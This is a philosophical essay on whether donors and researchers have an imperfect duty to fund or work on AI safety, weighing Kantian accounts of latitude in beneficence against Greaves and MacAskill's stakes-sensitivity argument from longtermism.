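# Do donors and researchers have an imperfect duty to support AI safety work?

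## The question and the ideas it rests on

Moral philosophers call a duty imperfect when it requires a person to pursue an end, such as helping others, but leaves some choice about how. Charity is the usual example. The idea is also relevant to AI safety work, meaning research, testing and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Much of this work depends on donors and researchers who could spend their money or time on something else.

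A donor has $5,000 to give away this year. A machine-learning researcher could spend the next two years on safety work, but would otherwise stay in an ordinary, well-paid job. Neither has promised anyone anything, and we can assume for now that neither helped create the danger from AI. Does the donor have a duty to give some of the money to AI safety, a duty only to give to some good cause, or no duty to give? Does the researcher have a duty to spend those two years on safety work, or would doing so be supererogatory, meaning good but not required?

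### Perfect and imperfect duties

A perfect duty fixes what a person must do, and usually to whom. Schroeder (2013), in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, gives the example of a loan, where the borrower owes a precise sum to a particular lender, often on a particular day. An imperfect duty leaves some choice, which philosophers call "latitude". Most people think that they must give something to charity, for example, but not that they must give as much as they can or give to any particular organisation. This latitude has limits, and on the view Schroeder describes, someone who gives away one per cent of her income has given too little.

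Latitude alone doesn't distinguish imperfect duties well, though, because nearly every duty leaves some choice about how to fulfil it. A borrower can repay $500 in five-dollar bills or by cheque. Only some choices matter morally, and philosophers have never agreed on which. Schroeder, who thinks that groups hold the duty before individuals do, cites a count of eight rival accounts of imperfect duty. Almost the only thing philosophers agree on is that if there are any imperfect duties, beneficence (doing good to others) is one of them.

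Part of the difficulty is that the terms "perfect" and "imperfect" have changed meaning several times. They originally concerned whether a right could be enforced in court or by arms. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), the Dutch jurist Grotius divided a person's rights into perfect ones, which he called faculties, and imperfect ones, which he called aptitudes. As Salam (2014) explains in *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations*, Grotius held that nobody may use either means to compel generosity, gratitude, pity or charity, unless some law adds a right to enforce it. On this view, a Roman war against the king of Cyprus for ingratitude was unjust. Grotius did accept exceptions, since he thought citizens could be made to hand over their grain to a common store during a famine.

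Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist of the next generation, kept the test of force and tried to explain it. He argued that society needs some rules to exist, while others only improve it, and that people may enforce the necessary ones more rigorously. In the passage that Liberty Matters' *On Duty Perfect and Imperfect* reproduces, he adds that it is foolish to prescribe a medicine more dangerous than the disease. Salam objects that the explanation does not fit the test. Pufendorf also believed that states exist to promote the public welfare, and on that view a law that merely improves society is legitimate. No society survives human extinction, so a duty to help prevent it looks perfect by Pufendorf's explanation, but it fails the test of force because no court would order a machine-learning researcher to work on safety.

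In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), Kant based the distinction on ends instead of force. He argued that other people can make me do something that serves their purposes, but only I can adopt those purposes as my own. Ethics therefore commands us to adopt ends, which Kant identifies as one's own perfection and the happiness of others. Since the command concerns the principle a person acts on (her "maxim") and not the particular act, it cannot specify exactly "how and how much" she should do.

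Kant argues for a duty of beneficence on the ground that each of us wants help when in need, and we can will this consistently only if we also make other people's needs our concern. But a principle of sacrificing one's own true needs for others' happiness would contradict itself if everyone followed it. So a person must give up part of her welfare, but reason does not determine how much. If she does too little, she shows a lack of virtue, which becomes vice only if she makes it her principle not to help.

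Kant's readers disagree about whether a donor may skip a year because she would like a holiday. *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* (*Kantian Review*, 2022) starts from the strict reading, on which nobody can say "I've done enough for now" unless some other moral demand takes precedence. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* cites an earlier footnote in which Kant defines a perfect duty as one that allows no exception for the sake of inclination, which suggests that imperfect duties do allow such exceptions. The 1797 text favours the strict reading, because Kant there describes latitude as only a permission to limit one principle of duty by another, as love of one's parents may limit love of one's neighbour. Still, a donor who skips one year has not obviously given up the end the duty requires her to have.

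John Stuart Mill distinguishes justice from beneficence by whether anyone has a right to what the duty requires. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he holds that others may exact every duty, including beneficence, from a person as they would a debt, if not by law then by public opinion or the reproaches of her conscience. But no one has a right to her beneficence. Mill argues that anyone who says mankind in general has such a right is treating beneficence as justice, since our utmost efforts would then be owed to our fellow creatures like a debt. His argument leaves open whether humanity has a claim on the researcher, but it shows that anyone who asserts such a claim needs an argument from justice and cannot derive it from a duty to do good.

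These versions classify the same cases differently. Grotius allows force in the famine, but Kant holds that nobody can be forced to adopt the welfare of others as an end, and Mill would say that no particular hungry person had a right to this farmer's generosity. Kant counts the duty to avoid suicide as perfect, yet no other person holds a matching right or is wronged in the way Grotius had in mind. Salam finds twelve ways of distinguishing perfect from imperfect duties in Kant alone, and they do not all agree.

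"The donor has an imperfect duty" might mean that nobody may force her to give, that she wrongs no one in particular by refusing, or that she may choose how to comply. These are separate claims, and the argument about AI safety is mostly about the third.

### Rescue and aid

Most philosophers test that freedom with a case from Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer wrote it in November 1971, when war, a cyclone and poverty had made at least nine million people from East Bengal refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million.

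Singer's argument rests on the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He also offers a weaker version, which is enough for the case of famine, that we ought to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a child's death. The principle applies regardless of distance or how many other people could help, so it also covers a Bengali refugee ten thousand miles away. Singer concludes that we have a duty to give to famine relief, and that it is wrong to spend the money on clothes we do not need.

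Schroeder calls the two cases Rescue and Aid. In Rescue, saving the child ruins a new $250 suit. In Aid, a $250 cheque to Oxfam gives one starving person lasting relief, $500 helps two people, and so on. Most people who believe in imperfect duties think the duty to help is stricter in Rescue. They would condemn anyone who left the child in the water, but they do not think that every spare $250 must go to Oxfam. Schroeder doubts that this intuition is obviously correct, but treats it as the one a theory of imperfect duty has to explain.

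The "and so on" matters because it makes the demand repeat. In the pond case, the rescuer ruins one suit and can then go home. The donor's $5,000 would cover twenty of Schroeder's cheques, and after the twentieth she would have as much reason to write another, at least until she had to give up something that mattered. Singer accepts this, saying that as the world stands we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering, and that our reluctance to believe it is no evidence against it.

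Singer also considers a more modest donor, who reasons that if everyone in her position gave £5 there would be enough, so she owes £5. He replies that the premise is hypothetical, and not everyone will give. I might feel less guilty about the drowning child if other people were standing around doing nothing, but I would be no less obliged to go in. This seems right as an answer to someone who uses other people's inaction as an excuse. It is less clear that the argument tells the donor how much to give when the need has no end.

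Donating to AI safety work is less like rescuing a drowning child from a pond than donating to famine relief is. A donor to famine relief can expect particular people to eat who otherwise would not. A donor to AI safety at best slightly reduces the chance of a disaster, and even if the disaster never happens, she will probably never know whether her money helped prevent it.

### Five kinds of choice

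To say that a duty leaves latitude is not very informative until one knows what the person may choose. For a contributor there are at least five possibilities:

- The occasion, meaning whether to help now or some other time. The donor might save this year's $5,000 and give next year, and the researcher might finish his current project first.
- The amount. She might give all of the $5,000 or a tenth of it. He might offer two years, or one day a week.
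- The recipient, that is, which people or organisation get the help. Two laboratories may do similar safety research, and one may be run by the donor's friend.
- The cause. AI safety competes with malaria, animal welfare, the local hospital and everything else that money and talent can improve.
- The method. A person who has settled on AI safety can still pay for technical research or for policy work, and the researcher can do research himself or keep his salary and donate part of it.

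A duty can leave some choices open and restrict others. Mill says we must practise beneficence, but "not towards any definite person, nor at any prescribed time", which leaves the recipient and the occasion open. Kant's "how and how much" covers method and amount. Neither phrase covers the choice of cause, which matters most here. If donors are free to choose the cause, they may owe a great deal in total but nothing to AI safety. If they are not, we need to explain what restricts their choice, perhaps the size of the stakes or the number of people at risk. A duty could also leave the cause open but restrict the method, so that nobody has to support AI safety but anyone who does must avoid wasteful methods.

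The donor can split $5,000 among five organisations, but the researcher has one career and can mostly give it to only one thing at a time. Kant's duty to cultivate one's own talents also applies to the researcher, and it is just as open. Kant says that no principle of reason fixes how far a person must develop his abilities, and that differences of circumstance leave the choice of occupation largely up to him. On this account, having a gift for machine learning does not by itself oblige the researcher to use it on safety.

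### Collective goods and existential risk

The other half of the question is what the contribution provides. A collective good, which economists call a public good, reaches everyone whether or not they paid, and one person's use of it leaves no less for anybody else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares it with other kinds of goods. An oil reserve is a private good, because its owners can keep others out and each barrel can be used only once. The operator of a satellite network can exclude people who do not pay, but an extra user leaves no less for the rest. Ocean fish are open to everyone, but each fish caught leaves fewer for others. A stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war have both features of a collective good.

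Much AI safety work is a public good, like a stable climate. If a researcher publishes a reliable way to detect that an AI system is deceiving its operators, any developer can use it, and if it prevents a catastrophe, it also protects people who have never heard of it.

Goods like this tend to be underfunded because each contributor receives only a small share of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the donor's $5,000 produced benefits worth $1 million, spread evenly over eight billion people. The world would gain two hundred times what she gave, but her own share would be about a hundredth of a cent, so the gift would make no sense as an investment in her own safety. Everyone else is in the same position, and each of them can enjoy whatever safety the others pay for. Blomquist and colleagues see the same pattern among companies and states, which bear the full costs of their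 safety measures but capture only part of the benefit. People not yet born would also gain, and they cannot pay. Self-interest therefore gives the donor almost no reason to contribute, which is why a moral duty might matter here.

Although collective goods tend to be undersupplied, a state or company with enough at stake may pay for one on its own, whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might sometimes treat AI safety this way.

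Not all safety work is a collective good. When a company privately tests whether its customer-service chatbot invents refund policies, it keeps the results and its own customers get most of the benefit, so it has a strong commercial reason to pay for the testing. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns donors that research close to what AI companies already have an incentive to do may achieve little extra, and contrasts it with research on how to verify treaties. But private testing also protects strangers when it stops a dangerous model from going on sale. Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, so it may bring everyone new risks as well as benefits.

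The largest claims for AI safety work concern existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A collapse of civilisation would count if humanity could never recover from it, even if millions of people survived. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if humanity could recover. AI safety work addresses both existential and recoverable catastrophes, so a person can think it worth supporting without believing that AI threatens extinction.

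Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, with at least $409 million in grants in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Other foundations and pooled funds give smaller sums, AI companies pay for their own safety work, and governments fund some university research. Individual donors and researchers can also contribute. The Transformative AI Fund accepts donations from the public, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity.

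## The view that contributors may choose whom to help and how

Suppose the donor gives all $5,000 to her local hospital and nothing to AI safety. Most people would say that she has met her obligation, which was to help someone. The best-developed defence of this answer comes from Kant's ethics. Kant holds that she must adopt the happiness of other people as an end, but having that end does not determine what she must do on a given day.

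Someone who has made it her end to learn the piano has to practise, and if she never does, we stop believing that this is her end. But the end doesn't determine when she practises, what she plays or how good she has to get. Kant thinks that everyone must make the happiness of others an end, but he leaves the pursuit of it similarly open. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:393), he writes that the duty has "a latitude for doing more or less" and that nobody can say exactly where its limits lie.

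Kant's argument for the duty to help others shows only that nobody can consistently will a world in which no one ever helps. In *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence*, Formosa and Sticker point out that a world in which everyone helps once in a lifetime passes the same test, because a person in trouble there would still have some hope of help. Kant's requirement that we treat humanity as an end in itself is stricter. On their reading, a donor must give weight to everyone's ends when she deliberates, and she must actually help some of those people. She can meet both conditions while giving to a hospital rather than to AI safety work, but she can't treat the people whom AI may endanger as no concern of hers.

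### How wide the latitude is

Thomas Hill, an American Kant scholar, gave the standard version of the generous reading of imperfect duties. In his view, a person may pass up a chance to help simply because she would rather do something else, provided she is ready to help on other occasions. So the donor may spend this year's $5,000 on a holiday if she gives in other years.

Rigorists think a donor may not decline to help just because she would rather do something else. Saunders, Slater and Sticker (2024), in *Kant and Overdemandingness I*, quote a typical rigorist principle from the philosopher Atterton, on which anyone who can do a beneficent act ought to do it unless she does something else that a duty prescribes. She could skip a donation to pay a debt or support her parents, but not to take a holiday. Jens Timmermann, another rigorist, illustrates how little choice remains with the example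 of two equally effective charities, Oxfam and the German agency Brot für die Welt. The donor can choose either one, but she has to give the money.

Rigorists base their view on the claim that Kant gives moral goodness a higher kind of worth than pleasure. If that is right, it is hard to see how a holiday, which morality merely permits, could ever justify passing up a chance to do something morally good. Alice Pinheiro Walla calls this the "lexical asymmetry problem". To answer it, defenders of the generous reading need to explain why the duty has latitude, rather than just assert that it does.

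Rigorists rely most on Kant's sentence describing latitude as permission only to limit one principle of duty by another. Richard Galvin replies in *Kant on Imperfect Duties* that Kant is giving an illustration there. Someone who puts her parents first hasn't given up on helping strangers, and neither has someone who takes an evening off. Galvin adds in a footnote that Kant would have used *nur* ("only") if he had meant to name the sole permissible ground. But the sentence does contain *nur*, both in the German that Sticker (2019) prints beside the translation in *A Funeral March for Those Drowning in Shallow Ponds?* and in another of Galvin's footnotes. The strict reading of that sentence is still the more natural one.

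Other texts support both the rigorist reading and the reading that allows latitude. Saunders and colleagues cite a remark that a person's "duty at each instant is to do all the good in his power". Kant also says in a draft that an imperfect duty commands as much as is possible under the given conditions. Galvin finds this very difficult to reconcile with latitude, though Kant left the passage out of the published book. But Kant's lectures mention a case of distress "that I had no obligation to relieve", and there would be hardly any such cases if the rigorists were right. Galvin thinks the balance of evidence favours latitude but that neither side can prove its reading.

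Galvin's philosophical arguments are stronger than his point about *nur*. If latitude were only a choice between equivalent means, imperfect duties would leave no more freedom than the duty to repay a loan. And an affluent person can nearly always do something to help somebody, so a strict duty to help would take up almost every free hour. Timmermann says there are probably many situations in which nothing we could do would count as acting on an imperfect duty, a claim Galvin calls wildly implausible. Timmermann could accept that Kant's ethics is this demanding, and he largely does.

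Some Kantians hope that other duties limit how much we must do for strangers, since we must also develop our talents, look after our families and stay happy enough to avoid temptation. Martin Sticker and Marcel van Ackeren argued in 2018, as Formosa and Sticker report, that these duties are too weak to do this. A duty to develop one's talents can't outweigh a stranger's life, and duties to one's children require only a minimum that leaves an affluent parent with plenty to give. The defence also permits a hobby only by treating it as a kind of obligation. Sticker and van Ackeren's own reading, as Saunders and colleagues describe it, is that we must help every time we can but need not help as much as we can. Since somebody always needs help, that could still require a great deal of us.

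Formosa and Sticker propose a compromise. Kant says that if I want everyone to be benevolent towards me, I must count myself among the "everyone" who benefits from benevolence, and that in benevolence I am closest to myself. A person's own permissible ends are therefore part of beneficence, and the donor's holiday needs no exemption from the duty. Being indifferent to others is wrong. Anyone who does better than that is more virtuous the more she helps, but she doesn't act wrongly by helping less than she could.

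This dispute matters less for AI safety than it first appears, because it is about whether the donor may spend the money on herself. Atterton's principle is as strict as any, but a gift to the hospital fully satisfies it because giving is a beneficent act. Only Timmermann's version might restrict the choice of cause. He allows free choice only between equivalent means, and someone could argue that a hospital and an AI safety fund are not equivalent. That argument would depend on whether a giver has to choose the more effective option, which is a separate question.

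### Having the end and acting on it

In *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties*, Portmore takes the idea of an end more literally than most, arguing that a person fulfils an imperfect duty by forming certain attitudes, including the intentions that make up her plans and policies. On his account, a duty to do at least one of several things is a perfect duty, however long the list, because it still prescribes an act. Dickens's Scrooge might do more on some occasion than that occasion requires, but he still violates the imperfect duty because, as a selfish miser, he hasn't made helping people one of his ends.

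The end must also be what Portmore, following Hill, calls life-shaping, meaning that it has a serious and continuing influence on how a person lives. It follows that she has a perfect duty to take a sufficient number of her favourable opportunities to help over her life. So if the donor gives to the hospital only to get her name on a wall, she hasn't fulfilled the duty. She may have done nothing wrong, though, if she is sincerely committed but can't afford to give this year.

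The account explains well why a single gift can't permanently discharge the duty. It is less helpful for deciding how much to give, because "sufficient" is about as vague as Kant's "more or less". It also makes compliance hard to observe, since two donors might send identical sums to the same AI safety fund for twenty years when only one of them has adopted the end the duty requires.

Herman (2014), in *Thinking About Imperfect Duties*, gives a different explanation of why imperfect duties leave room for choice. Helping is one of the ways people build relationships, so the duty to help needs this discretion to achieve its purpose. The discretion isn't there for the helper's convenience. If a child trips, a faster stranger usually has no good reason to get there before the parent, who may comfort the child or teach her to get up by herself. Herman calls this "expressive discretion, not bare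 choice".

Herman therefore begins by asking whose needs are our needs. Family, friends, colleagues and neighbours come first, and caring for them can take over a person's life without making it any less her own. On this view, beneficence grows out of people's existing attachments and projects, whereas the usual view treats it as a burden on them. But Herman also thinks we have to notice when our time and money would be better directed elsewhere, so her view doesn't permit us to help only our friends.

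Herman extends the account to strangers with an example of seven people who swim out to someone floundering in the water. The first to arrive pulls him out. The rescued person owes that swimmer no special debt, because all seven were trying and the one who reached him acted as a delegate for the rest. Herman says this of cases where many people are ready to help and not all of them are needed. A researcher who stays in his ordinary job might therefore regard safety researchers as his delegates, but only if he were willing to do safety work himself and enough people were already doing it.

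She also warns that having to rely too much on private individuals for the moral work in some area, such as welfare or safe working conditions, can be a sign that public institutions have failed. The same might be true of AI safety work that depends on donations. That would be a reason to press governments to fund it, but it wouldn't by itself excuse donors from giving in the meantime.

### What the donor and the researcher may do

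The hospital gift is permissible on nearly all of these readings. According to the abstract of Hill's *Duties and Choices in Philanthropic Giving*, the general duty to promote happiness does not specify whose happiness to promote, by what means or to what extent. The donor may therefore choose both the recipient and the cause. Herman would want to know more about the donor's reasons, but a donor whose father was treated at the hospital, or who thinks of its patients as neighbours, has the right kind of reason.

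A machine-learning researcher is free to go his whole life without working on safety if he does something substantial for others in another way, such as donating part of his salary or teaching in the evenings. His ordinary job probably doesn't count by itself, even if customers benefit from it, because he may be doing it purely for the pay. He can't plausibly say that safety work would make him neglect his talents, since he would go on using much the same skills. A violinist who gave up music to distribute mosquito nets might have that excuse.

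The readings do differ on when a donor must give and how much. Hill lets the donor skip a year because she feels like it, which a rigorist wouldn't allow. Herman would more readily accept a skipped year if the money went to a friend in crisis than if the donor just preferred to keep it. Portmore would presumably look at her pattern of giving over many years. But none of them thinks that a donor may give as little as she likes. Even Galvin, whose reading is lenient, doubts that a $5 cheque from Elon Musk to Oxfam would count as acting beneficently. Kant thought that the very rich should regard their giving as required and not especially praiseworthy. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Ethics of Giving*, Hill connects this with Kant's belief that great wealth often results from unjust institutions.

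The choice of how to help is the least controversial. Nobody in this debate thinks that the donor must prefer technical research to policy work as such, or that the researcher must give his time when he could give money. But Herman says that we should help without causing unnecessary waste, so even on her view an organisation that wastes what it is given would be a poor choice.

Even with so much left open, it is sometimes possible to tell that a person hasn't adopted the end. The clearest case is someone who makes it a principle never to help, which Kant calls vice. Such people are rare, so we would usually have to infer it from years of conduct. Formosa and Sticker think that if someone hardly ever helps anybody, in a world full of people she could easily save, she is lying or deceiving herself when she says that she cares. Galvin holds that a person who helps only those he cares about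 has renounced the general duty.

A single refusal to work on AI safety is weak evidence that someone is indifferent to others. A researcher who turns down a safety job may doubt that AI is dangerous, or may already give a third of his income to malaria prevention. But if he believed that the danger was grave and that he could help with little sacrifice, yet never considered it and did nothing for anyone else, his failure to work on safety would be part of a wider indifference. Even then, he could correct this by committing seriously to another cause.

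### When someone nearby is dying

The most common objection to this freedom is that it seems to disappear in cases of easy rescue. The moral philosopher Brad Hooker imagines two strangers who need help. One is much needier, and I could help that person far more. If the duty lets me choose whom to help, I may help the other one. Or suppose that I saved someone's life this morning and could now save a second person without any sacrifice. Surely I can't refuse because I have already helped today.

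Sticker shows that this problem arises even for someone who always puts duty before pleasure. A woman sees a child drowning and takes out her violin to practise, not because she enjoys it but because she has a duty to develop her talents. Another woman hurries past the child to help a friend move a piano, which is also beneficent. Neither woman violates Atterton's principle. Just making the duty stricter therefore doesn't solve the problem, and Kantians need to explain why the child comes first.

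One solution is to say that rescue falls under a second duty. Hill holds that besides the general duty to help others, there is a stricter duty to help people in distress when one easily can, and he has said that only the general duty lets people pass up occasions to help. In 1984, Herman defended a separate duty of aid for emergencies. Formosa and Sticker object that a duty like Herman's might be as demanding as Singer's principle because there is so much distress in the world.

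Sticker tries to derive the same result from the duty of beneficence itself. He begins with why I can't will a world without help. I might be willing to forgo help with trivial things if nobody could ask me for such help either, but I can't accept everyone ignoring me when my life is in danger. Kant's argument therefore depends on distress (his word is *Noth*), and Sticker thinks that whatever makes an end a duty should also guide how we pursue it. Someone who sees a drowning child and gives no special weight to distress has missed the reason for having the end at all. She could also postpone her violin practice until tomorrow, when it would be too late to save the child.

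This also deals with Hooker's second case. If I were drowning, I wouldn't accept a bystander's excuse that he had rescued someone last week, so I can't will that everyone may use it. The child still has no right to my help on Kant's view, but I would be wrong to walk away.

Formosa and Sticker are more lenient. They concede that someone who has ruined his clothes in many rescues and once decides not to stop might not be guilty of indifference. Someone who saves a child on Monday and lets another drown on Tuesday because he got wet the day before comes very close to indifference, but they won't say that he must have acted wrongly. They think a theory that doesn't demand too much has to accept this. That seems a lot to accept, and Sticker's own earlier argument suggests that a Kantian need not accept it.

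That argument may prove too much, because a person dying of malaria on another continent wouldn't accept the bystander's excuse either. Sticker leaves open whether his reasoning applies to donations for people far away, though he allows someone to take a break from charity work when endless helping would erode her other abilities.

### Whether AI risk is an emergency

According to an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, a single emergency at a pond and an ongoing one that kills people around the world every day both seem to trigger the same duty to save lives. Portmore distinguishes the two with an example adapted from Travis Timmerman. Near your home are hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child in it. It costs $200 to pull one out, and whenever a child is saved or drowns, another takes its place. Portmore calls a lone drowning child a golden opportunity to help, which you have to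 take. The children in the hundreds of ponds are only favourable opportunities, and you have to take enough of them.

An AI catastrophe would be distress in Sticker's sense, since it would threaten people's lives and everything else they care about. He defines an emergency more narrowly, as distress that is immediate. This seems to exclude a disaster that hasn't begun, though what matters may be when people must act rather than when the harm occurs. If a dam will burst in the spring and engineers can repair it only this week, the emergency is this week. People who think advanced AI could soon escape human control believe something similar about safety research. On their view, researchers can't put it off for ten years, just as the violinist can't wait until tomorrow to save the child.

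In other respects, AI risk seems more like the case of the hundreds of ponds. The donor can give every year, and none of her donations will eliminate the risk. Her giving is also less like a rescue than that of Portmore's passer-by, whose $200 is certain to save a child, because her $5,000 only makes a disaster slightly less likely. So even if the opportunity to prevent extinction is unique for humanity, it may not be rare for her.

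Sticker's test of excuses also gives a different result here than in the case of one bystander and one child, where nobody else can take up the neglected task. The donor is one of the people in danger, so we can ask whether she would accept it if somebody else said, "I don't support AI safety, but I do support a hospital." It seems that she could, because she needs enough people to work on the problem but may want some of the others to run hospitals. She couldn't accept this excuse from everybody, but people who each choose a serious cause and stick to it don't normally all choose the same one. If it became clear that almost no one was working on AI safety, her excuse would be much weaker.

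For most contributors, then, AI risk is closer to a standing need, and they remain free to choose another cause. There could be exceptions. If a researcher discovered that a company was about to release a model with a dangerous flaw, and he could stop the release with a phone call, he would have no more latitude than the passer-by at the pond. His duty would be less clear if a safety project urgently needed two years of his time and nobody else could do the work. Like the passer-by, he would be the only person able to help, but two years of a career is a much greater sacrifice than a ruined suit. Hill's stricter duty applies when one can help easily, and Sticker's argument also concerns rescues that require little sacrifice.

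## The view that high stakes call for a near-best choice

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) uses two cases to explain when people are no longer free to do less than the best. In the first, a child asks you to wade into a shallow pond and fetch her football. You judge that she would enjoy having it back more than you would mind ruining your clothes, so wading in would do the most good, but most people think you may stay dry. In the second, the child is drowning, and you have to go in. You would ruin the same clothes in both cases, but saving the child makes the world much better than staying dry would, while fetching the football makes it only slightly better.

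Sticker explains the duty to save the child by the child's immediate distress, so his explanation does not easily extend to AI risk. If the size of the stakes explains the duty instead, the donor can have a duty to help prevent a disaster even if it is neither close nor certain, and it may be wrong for her to give her $5,000 to the hospital.

### From high stakes to a duty

The full argument is in Greaves and MacAskill (2021), *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. It starts from a claim about value, which is that in the most important decisions people face today, the options that do nearly the most good are those that are nearly best for the far future. This doesn't yet imply that anyone has to choose them. A consequentialist, who thinks we should always do what has the best results, would draw that conclusion at once, but most people think there are limits on what morality can ask. Greaves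 and MacAskill therefore add an argument that they think non-consequentialists can accept too:

- Suppose that very much is at stake, that no serious moral constraint stands in the way, and that a person would give up only comparatively minor prerogatives. Then she ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
- The most important decisions that people face today meet all three conditions.
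- So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

The first premise, the stakes-sensitivity principle, is that high stakes call for a near-best choice. The stakes are how much better some of a person's options are than others. A constraint is a prohibition, such as the one on torture, and a prerogative is a permission to give one's own life and projects extra weight. What a person ought to do depends on what she should believe when she chooses, so a donor who backs a promising project has done nothing wrong if it fails.

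Greaves and MacAskill present the principle as very moderate. It allows that some acts are always wrong, and that a parent may always save her own child whatever else is at stake. They argue that morality must be at least this sensitive to stakes, because otherwise we get views like Kant's, that one may not lie even to save a friend's life. They also point to wartime, when people plausibly lose their ordinary permission to buy luxuries, live with their families or avoid serious danger.

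The wartime example is weaker evidence than it looks. A Briton in 1940 had duties as a citizen, the law could conscript her, and her neighbours were making the same sacrifices. Any of these might explain why she had to do her part, even if she had no general duty to do what was best for the world. The drowning child is a better example because the passer-by has no such ties to the child.

Greaves and MacAskill point out in a note that the stakes-sensitivity principle resembles the weaker version of Singer's principle. But the two differ for a donor who has only $5,000 and can't fund AI safety without giving up a gift to famine relief. Singer's weaker version never requires her to sacrifice anything as significant as that gift, so it doesn't determine which she should choose. The stakes-sensitivity principle does, because it is based on a comparison of her options.

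In a 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill used a stronger premise, that high stakes tend to outweigh constraints and prerogatives in general, so one ought to do whatever is best. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Staking our future* that there are strong grounds for rejecting that version. The 2021 principle is harder to attack because it doesn't cover cases where a serious constraint applies.

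### Why the stakes might be very high

The second premise rests on the number of people who might live in the future. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley suppose that humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving for the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. That gives an expected future population of at least 100 trillion. If £1 billion of grants achieved a 0.001 per cent reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe that made this future nearly worthless, the grants would do as much good as saving a billion lives. A £10,000 donation would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, whereas the best charities that help people now save about four lives for the same money.

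If $1 billion buys the same reduction in risk, the donor's $5,000 gift to AI safety would save 5,000 lives in expectation. The same gift would save one or two lives at the best global health charity, and probably fewer at a local hospital.

Other assumptions would reverse the ranking. Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which the expected population is still 100 trillion, but the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001 per cent and $1 billion removes 0.001 per cent of that chance. Spending on AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100, which is less than bednets save. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable, but admit that the matter is contentious and that little objective evidence exists about the key numbers.

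By Greaves and MacAskill's own figures, any one donor has a tiny chance of making a difference. They treat one in 100,000 as a cautious estimate of the chance that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. If smaller sums have proportional effects, the donor's $5,000 has a one in twenty billion chance of averting it. Putting on a seatbelt for a one-mile drive cuts the risk of death by more than that, about one in a billion, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that people may have other reasons for wearing one.

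Greaves and MacAskill think one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail is that it may rely too heavily on tiny chances of enormous benefits. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody, and it seems at least permissible to save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill reply with a result by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Imagine a series of options that starts with a certain, modest benefit, where each step offers a slightly lower chance of a much larger benefit. Anyone who prefers the first option to the last must at some step refuse an enormous increase in the benefit because of a tiny drop in the odds, unless her preferences are circular. That is a real drawback, though Greaves and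 MacAskill say that research on the alternatives is too young to settle the question.

### What the argument asks of the donor and the researcher

The argument applies most clearly to a donor who has already decided how much to give. Sending the $5,000 to an AI safety fund costs her no more than sending it to the hospital. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, donations that help guide the development of superintelligent AI meet all three conditions. On this view, it would be wrong for her to choose the hospital.

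A donor would still have some choice, because several options might be close to the best. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley also recommend work on preventing pandemics and research into which projects help the long-term future most. They also suggest putting money into a fund that waits for a better opportunity, such as the period before advanced AI is widely deployed. The argument therefore leaves her some choice of recipient, method and perhaps timing. It restricts her choice of cause much more, but it requires her to choose AI safety only if AI safety does far more good than the other long-term causes.

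It is less certain whether she must give the $5,000 at all. Greaves and MacAskill say that how much a person should give is slightly less clear than where she should give it, because a larger gift leaves her less to spend on her own life. Still, their 2019 draft counts living "somewhat more frugally" among the comparatively minor sacrifices, and a donor who skips an expensive holiday gives up little more than that.

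They also think career choice is one of the clearest cases. The 2019 draft gives the example of Adam, a young graduate who can train as either a development economist or an AI safety researcher. The considerations that favour giving money to AI safety might also favour his working on it. But Adam has to train for something, and neither career obviously demands more of him than the other, whereas our researcher would have to leave a well-paid job for two years.

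Greaves and MacAskill accept that choosing a career for the sake of the long-term future might involve some sacrifice, but say it is nowhere near the kind that a person might have an absolute right to refuse. That is probably true of two years on a lower salary. It doesn't follow that the sacrifice is comparatively minor, because many sacrifices are greater than a ruined suit but smaller than the life of one's child.

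Much depends on what "comparatively" means. If it means "compared with the stakes", almost any sacrifice is minor beside trillions of lives, and the condition protects nobody. Greaves and MacAskill can't mean only that, since they allow that a parent may always save her own child. If it means "compared with other sacrifices that people may refuse to make", the principle doesn't specify which those are. The researcher could accept the principle and still doubt that it covers two years of his career. The donor would find the principle harder to avoid, since redirecting her gift requires almost no sacrifice from her.

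### Unruh's reply

Charlotte Unruh, a philosopher at the University of Southampton, objects to the principle itself. She argues that it assumes a general duty to do as much good as possible unless something outweighs that duty, a view she calls "constrained utilitarianism". Her chapter, "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), which also includes a version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper.

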